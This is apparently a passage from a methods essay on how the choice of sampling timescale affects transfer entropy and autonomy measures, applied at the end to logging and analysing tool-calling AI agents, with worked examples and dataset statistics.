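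The simulations support the net measure as much as they support time reversal. When coarse recording of a one-way process creates a false link, that link is usually much weaker than the true one, as in the earlier averaging example, so subtracting it doesn't change the direction.

The two-way loop does not have this protection. Its net flow from X to Y is +0.35 nats when every step is sampled and −0.25 nats when every third step is sampled, and reversing time swaps the values for the two directions exactly in both records. The stricter test therefore gives X as the driver in the full data and Y as the driver in the sparse data. The errors are uncorrelated in both records, so one-way influence is the only condition of the proof that fails. Winkler and colleagues leave two-way influence to future work.

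Slow sampling can also create same-time dependence, which breaks the other condition. Winkler and colleagues give an example, with an error correlation of 0.6, of a process that could be a one-way influence, a mixture of two unrelated signals or a mixture of two signals that influence each other. Variances and covariances cannot distinguish these three cases. In their simulations, the test also gave false positives when an unrecorded third series drove both X and Y.

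### Is autonomy relative to a timescale?

One could reply that autonomy is relative to a timescale. A person may be independent of the weather from minute to minute but not from season to season. On this view, the table for S and E contains no contradiction, and the verdict only needs to specify a timescale.

Krakauer and colleagues partly agree. They call the choice of timescale "instrumentally critical" because very short or very long scales are unlikely to show the regularities their measures need. They expect the search for individuals to identify the right scale. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) builds on their work. It varies a parameter of its analysis and assigns two individuals greater individuality the wider the range of values over which the split between them persists.

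The relative view handles the isolated series well. The series' current state only weakly predicts its state ten steps later, and 0.13 nats measures that correctly. But the timescale alone doesn't determine the value. Averaging over the same ten steps gives 0.34 nats, so the verdict also depends on the recording method.

The view is less convincing for the earlier pair of series whose influences cancel. They affect each other at every native step but look unrelated at every even sampling interval. Saying that they form one system over three steps, two over four and one again over five accurately describes what can be predicted from each record, but it doesn't help answer whether the two series interact.

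### Is some timescale privileged?

The alternative is that one timescale is the right one and the others give distorted views of it. There are at least three proposals for finding it.

If intervening on X changes Y, the two are coupled, even if a sparse record suggests otherwise. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of their autonomy measure for systems whose interactions are known, which removes the ambiguity about whether the system or the environment caused a correlation. *Individuality from information and intervention* also relies on interventions, because two exact copies of an object contain the same information and can't be told apart by measuring that information alone.

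In the two-way loop, raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.8 one step later, while raising Y by 1 raises X by 0.4 three steps later. By intervening on each variable, an experimenter who observes every step can measure both effects and their delays, and tell which effect is larger.

An experimenter who intervenes but observes only every other step can still miss a link. In the pair with cancelling routes, a brief push to the first series has no effect on the second series two steps later, so the result agrees with the sparse record. Holding the first series 1 unit higher for both steps does change the second series, by 0.2. Intervention can therefore establish that a link exists, but the experimenter still has to choose how long to intervene and when to observe.

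**Predictive closure.** Another proposal is to choose the scale at which a system's own states best predict its future, without information about its environment. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version of their paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues prove that a closed system is also self-sufficient, meaning that its earlier states add nothing to the prediction once its present state is known.

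Closure cannot select a scale for the isolated series, which is closed at every scale. For the pair with cancelling routes, each series is closed at every even interval, so closure selects the wrong scale for finding their interaction. Closure also becomes trivial at long intervals, because neither S nor E predicts much by then. In the table, nC falls to 0.026 nats at 50 steps and continues towards zero.

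Requiring the system to carry information about its environment avoids the trivial cases. Krakauer and colleagues measure this as A* − A, which they call non-trivial informational closure. In the table it is largest, at 0.27 nats, when every step is sampled, so choosing the timescale that maximizes it would mean choosing the finest record available.

Even the link between closure and self-sufficiency depends on how the system is recorded. The proof requires that the present states of the system and environment together contain everything useful about the past, and averaging breaks this assumption. For ten-step averages of the isolated series, G is 0.32 nats with one past average and 0.34 nats with the whole past. The latest average is therefore no longer sufficient, although the system is still closed.

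**Causal effectiveness.** Erik Hoel and colleagues argued in 2016 that the privileged scale is the one at which a system has the most causal power over itself, and that this scale can be coarser than the finest one in both space and time. A coarser description can also score higher on effective information, a simpler measure from the same line of research. To calculate it, researchers set a system to each of its possible states equally often and measure how much information the chosen state gives about the next one.

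Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and once in the fourth, it stays there. Effective information is 0.56 nats. Treating the first three as a single state leaves two states that each lead to themselves with certainty, and effective information rises to 0.69 nats. This increase depends on the choice to set the system to its fourth state half of the time in the coarse description but only a quarter of the time in the fine one.

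Skipping values does not bring this advantage. In a first-order process with the same set of interventions, waiting longer can only lose information about the initial state. For the pair with cancelling routes, setting both series at random with their usual variances gives 0.53 nats of information about their state one step later and 0.18 nats about their state two steps later. Maximal effectiveness therefore correctly selects the native step, at which the coupling is visible and which closure did not select.

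The two-way loop is harder because its two influences have different delays. Keeping only the values at a single interval will distort at least one of them, whatever rule sets that interval. To test which variable influences which, each link needs its own delay. If the question is instead how well a system predicts itself, the interval should match the period over which the answer matters, such as the time between two decisions.

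## Choose a timescale for AI agents that act through tool calls

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web search or a program that edits files. The model writes a request (a tool call), the tool returns a result, and the model reads it before producing its next output. Someone overseeing an agent may want to know how much the agent, its tools and its user each determine what happens. Transfer entropy could help, but an agent's record is a list of events at irregular times, so the analyst has to choose how to divide the record into time steps before computing it.

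### How irregular the record is

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions, containing about 430,000 tool calls, from 43 developers using two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026.

| Delay | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generates its output | 5.7 s | 22 s | 1.4 min |
| Tool returns a result | 0.3 s | 13.6 s | 3.6 min |
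| User sends the next message | 1.4 min | 20.6 min | 13.9 hours |

Tool calls that took more than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of total tool time. Waiting for the user took up 92% of session time.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long whole turns last in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

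Zhu and colleagues measured a similar quantity and found a median of 38 seconds but a 99th percentile of 44 minutes, so very long turns were roughly ten times as common among the developers they studied as among Claude Code users in general. An analyst should measure the delays in the deployment under study instead of borrowing either set of figures.

### Four clocks

| Clock | What it keeps | What it loses |
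|---|---|---|
| Fixed bins, such as one row per second | Real durations | The order of events within a bin |
| Event order, one row per event | Which event came first | How much time passed |
| One row per cycle, a call with its result | Which result belongs to which call | The order within the row |
| Continuous time | Order and durations | Most of the content of calls and results |

No single bin width suits delays this varied. With one-second bins, a call that takes 0.3 seconds starts and ends in the same bin 70% of the time. Bins of 0.1 seconds would separate the start from the end, but the history would then need 2,160 bins to cover a call of 3.6 minutes. Even one-second bins would mostly be empty, because the average session lasted 8.2 hours, or about 29,500 such bins, and contained about 100 tool calls.

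Indexing the data by event order leaves no empty rows, but it treats a gap of 0.1 seconds and a gap of ten hours alike. It also makes fast and slow agents hard to compare. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which several AI agents act at their own pace, the median time from an observation to a completed turn was 2.4 seconds for the fastest model and 8.7 seconds for the slowest. The fastest took a median of 13 turns per run and the slowest four. If the fast agent transferred 0.1 bits per turn to the others and the slow one 0.2, the slow agent would transfer more per turn but less per run, 0.8 bits against 1.3.

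Continuous time avoids both problems, and the event-based estimator described earlier can use the time stamps directly. But it measures how well one series predicts when events occur in another. Every result follows a request, so the transfer entropy rate from agent to tool will be high even if the tool ignores the request's content. If the tool always took exactly the same time to respond, the rate would be infinite, as it was for the delayed copy. Continuous time is better suited to questions about timing, such as whether a failed call makes the agent act sooner. To study this, the analyst can treat failures and successes as separate event series, which preserves some of the content.

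### Where a row starts can reverse the direction

In this example, each request and each result is a single bit. In cycle n, the agent sends A(n), and the tool returns B(n), which matches A(n) with probability 0.9. The agent's next request, A(n+1), matches B(n) with probability 0.6. The agent therefore affects the tool strongly, while the tool affects the agent weakly.

Over a full cycle, each series matches its own previous value with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Write H(p) for the entropy, in bits, of a two-way outcome with probability p. In event order, the predictor of B(n) can use A(n), because the request comes first. The two flows are then

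agent to tool: H(0.58) − H(0.9) = 0.981 − 0.469 = 0.51 bits

tool to agent: H(0.58) − H(0.6) = 0.981 − 0.971 = 0.01 bits

Multiplying by 0.693 converts these values to nats. The table compares event order with two ways of grouping the same events into rows.

| Clock | Agent to tool | Tool to agent | Same-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event order | 0.51 | 0.01 | none |
| Each row holds a call and its result | 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
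| Each row holds a result and the next call | 0.51 | 0 | 0.01 |

When a row holds a call and its result, A(n) and B(n) share a time step, so the prediction of B(n) can use only earlier rows. The previous call does not improve the prediction, because it can affect B(n) only through the previous result, which is already in the tool's own past. The measured flow from agent to tool is therefore zero, leaving only the weak flow from tool to agent. An analyst who reported only directed flows would conclude that the tool controls the agent.

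Starting each row with the result instead reverses the conclusion. The total is 0.52 bits per cycle in all three cases, and only the split between directed and same-time dependence changes. More data and longer histories would not help, because the figures already assume unlimited data and each series' latest value contains everything useful about its own past.

The same-time link is easier to resolve here than in quarterly economic data, because a result cannot come before its request. An analyst who needs one row per cycle can recover the event-order values by adding the current request to the predictors of the current result, while still excluding the current result from the predictors of the current request. This requires a record that preserves the order of events within each row. For example, the dataset from Zhu and colleagues has one row for each model output and the tool calls it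 produced, plus a list of the timed events within that row.

### Log when each call starts, ends and becomes visible

*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) presents a tracing tool with a suitable format. It records a start time, an end time and a parent identifier for every user request, model call, tool call and function that coordinates them. The parent identifiers show which calls are nested inside others.

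Start and end times may still leave out a delay that matters. Zhu and colleagues could compare the time from call to result with the tool's running time for about 253,000 Codex calls. The first totaled 418 hours and the second 342. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, but the 99th percentile was 10 seconds, and they suspect that some calls were waiting for approval. If so, a log with only start and end times would count the wait for a person's decision as time the tool spent running. The log should therefore record approvals as separate events.

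Some results arrive through a later call than the one that started the work. Codex, for instance, has a tool that can wait for an earlier command to finish. The log should give each command an identifier so that the analyst can match each output to the request that caused it.

A message can also reach the model some time after it is sent. In these coding agents, a message that the user sends while the agent is working arrives with the next tool result. If that result takes three minutes, nothing the agent does in the meantime can be a response to the message. An analysis should therefore use the delivery time when predicting the agent's actions and the sending time when predicting the user's.

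An agent can respond to any earlier result that is still in its context, the text the model reads before each output, so the relevant history can be very long. In about 10% of the sessions, the software replaced most of the context with a summary. The log should record when this happened, because the replaced results can then affect the agent only through the summary or through changes they caused elsewhere, such as in a file.

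All of this requires knowing which events belong to the same session. *SMetric* (2026), a study of two clusters serving a commercial coding agent, had to reconstruct session identifiers because the requests did not carry any. Anthropic has no reliable way to group requests to its public API into sessions, so it analysed those tool calls one at a time. Ungrouped tool calls can show what agents do, but they cannot be used to calculate transfer entropy, which requires each agent's own past.

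### Pending results, parallel work and clock error

Analysts often fill the gaps in an irregular record by repeating the last value. For a tool call, this treats an old result as current while a new one is pending. In the example with bits, suppose the model takes 5.7 seconds to write each request and the analyst takes snapshots at random times. If the tool takes 0.3 seconds, the latest request and the filled-in result match in 88.5% of snapshots. If the tool takes a minute, they match in only 63%. The slower tool looks much less dependent on the agent, although the influence is the same in both cases. Recording the result as "pending" until the new one arrives avoids this.

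Filling also inflates the number of observations. In the average session, one-second rows would repeat each tool result almost 300 times. A test that treated those rows as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

Carrying a value forward is correct when the value stays the same. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) models a network in which one randomly chosen agent at a time writes a new response, using its neighbours' latest ones. The other agents keep their current responses, so each one's last value is still its true state. A file's contents also stay the same until something edits them, but an old search result or share price may no longer be accurate.

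Event order can also mislead when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose it starts two calls together that read the same file, and one returns after 0.3 seconds and the other after 20. The fast result will help predict the slow one, although neither affected the other. It is better to treat calls issued together as simultaneous, and to predict each result from what happened before the calls began and any recorded change to the tool's environment while it ran. Steps with several calls are fairly rare in the data from Zhu and colleagues, where steps average 1.2 calls and the 99th percentile is four.

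When an agent delegates work to subagents, the analysis needs a separate series for each subagent. Messages and edits to shared files should be recorded as separate events, since subagents can affect one another through them. If everything were merged into a single sequence, the order of events would depend on which subagent happened to finish first.

If the agent and the tool run on different machines, their clocks may differ. For example, the agent's machine might log a request at 10.0 seconds and its result at 10.3, while the tool's machine logs the start of the work at 10.6 and the end at 10.8. Sorting by timestamp would put the result before the work that produced it. Since the tool cannot have started before the request or finished after the result arrived, its clock must be between 0.5 and 0.6 seconds ahead. Repeating this calculation over many calls narrows the range. The order of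 two events on different machines is unknown if they are closer together than the remaining uncertainty.

### Choose the clock from the question

Event order is usually the best timescale for studying control of a single action. It can be used to test whether a request's content affects its result, and whether that result affects the next request. The call's duration doesn't matter much when the call runs alone.

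Transfer entropy from the agent to the tool would be zero if the agent in the example always sent the same bit, even with the mechanism connecting them unchanged. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a measure called empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions could carry about future states. For a single call in the example, empowerment is 0.53 bits whatever the agent usually sends. Empowerment is the better measure of what an agent could do.

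Measuring control of a task requires looking further ahead. In the example, a request carries 0.53 bits of information about its own result, 0.012 bits about the next result and 0.0003 bits about the one after that. The agent controls each action but has almost no lasting effect on what follows. For a real task, the analyst can use one row per user request, with the initial instruction and the final outcome as variables, or keep event order and predict many events ahead. Tasks vary in length, so the analyst should report results per task as well as per event. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median user request involved two tool calls and the 99th percentile was 113.

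Fixed bins of an hour or a day become reasonable for a whole deployment. The variables might be the number of actions an agent takes, how often people intervene and which permissions they have granted. Human oversight can look different at this scale. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An analysis of individual actions would probably show human influence falling with experience, while an analysis of interruptions per turn would show it rising.

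Turn length does not measure autonomy in the sense used for boundary verdicts. Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy, because a more capable model could do the same work in less time. A long turn might also consist mostly of waiting for one slow tool.

The analyst should repeat the calculation with at least one clock besides the main one. Grouping the events both ways, with the call first and with the result first, is a check that needs no new data. The robustness protocol for boundary verdicts also applies here, with clocks in place of sampling intervals.

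### What studies of language-model agents have measured

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied information decomposition to groups of ten agents playing a game in which their guesses had to sum to a hidden number. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The main experiment had 600 groups in three conditions. Agents in the first received only basic instructions, those in the second also had personas, and those in the third had personas and were told to think about what the others might do. Riedl concluded that the agents' guesses carried synergistic information about the group's future.

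The time step was one round of the game, and Riedl reported results only for a lag of one round. Riedl extensively checked other choices, including the number of bins, the entropy estimator, the length of the game and the method of removing trends, and some of them affected the results. With three bins instead of two, synergy appeared in the first two conditions but not the last under one method of removing trends, and only in the last under another. Since the conclusion is this sensitive to binning, it may also be sensitive to the lag.

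Checking matters in this game because groups often swung between guessing too high and too low. If a group alternated exactly, the group error in one round would give one bit of information about the error in the next round and one bit about the error two rounds later. If the analyst kept only every second round, the error would never change, so it would give no information. Varying the lag and thinning the record are therefore separate tests.

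Riedl and Rosas (2026) write in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the choice of timescale is "not given by the theory". They ask researchers to state the lag they used and report at least one alternative. They also describe a study of activity inside language models that uses one token (a word or part of a word) as the time step. That study's results concern processing within a model, so they do not show how an agent and its tools affect each other.

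*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) applies transfer entropy to conversations, with each message as one time step. It uses a language model to predict a speaker's next message, then blocks the model's access to another speaker's earlier messages and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, information flow averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction.

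Dividing by the number of tokens also sets a timescale. The persuasion result would probably hold in bits per message, because one speaker's messages would have to be about 34 times as long as the other's to cancel the difference. A result on therapy is less robust. The flow from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones, and a twofold difference in the length of clients' replies could remove that gap. Both results also come from conversations between people, not between an agent and its tools.

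*CASPIAN* (2026) estimates transfer entropy between AI agents turn by turn to detect attacks that spread from one agent to another. When a link has no event in a turn, the method adds no new evidence for that link, which is safer than repeating the last value.

No study of language-model agents appears to have tested whether its conclusions about information flow hold at a different timescale. The recommendations in this section are therefore inferences from econometrics, neuroscience and simple calculations. Public data could support some such tests. The released version of the *TraceLab* dataset is suitable for studying timing, but not for measuring how the content of a tool result affects the next request, because it omits the text of messages and tool results to protect privacy.

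### Alter or delay a tool result

An analyst who controls the software can also randomize the tool's results. In the example with bits, the flow from tool to agent is only 0.01 bits, partly because the agent's own request already predicts most of the result. If the analyst replaces the result with a random bit, the agent's next request still matches it with probability 0.6, but the result no longer depends on the previous request. The measured information rises to 1 − H(0.6), or 0.029 bits. Detecting the tool's influence at the 5% significance level with 80% probability then takes about 200 cycles, compared with about 660 when the analyst only observes.

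*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses a similar approach for debates between language models. To measure a peer's influence, it deletes the peer's message, or blocks the model's attention to it, and observes how the model's decision changes. The same comparison would work for a tool result, by running the agent from the same starting point with the original result and with an altered one. Because language models often sample their outputs, each version needs many runs. Altered results can lead to harmful actions, so these experiments belong in a test environment.

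The experimenter can also test the effect of timing alone by holding back a random half of the results for, say, ten seconds without changing their content. If the agent waits, its next request should come ten seconds later and otherwise be the same on average. If it continues with other work, the experimenter can compare its actions before and after the result arrives to see what the result changed. This experiment needs real timestamps because an analysis that uses only the order of events would miss the delay.

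A delay can also affect the agent by leading its user to interrupt it. Anthropic found that 17% of interruptions to Claude Code happened because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. An experiment on the tool alone should therefore run without a user or record interruptions as a separate outcome.

How an experimenter divides information into turns may also matter. Riedl and Rosas cite findings that language models do worse when instructions are split across turns, even though the whole conversation stays in the context. Delivering two results together instead of one at a time may change what the agent does, whereas regrouping a finished log changes only the measurement. An experiment on timing should keep the number and order of messages the same, so that only the delay differs.
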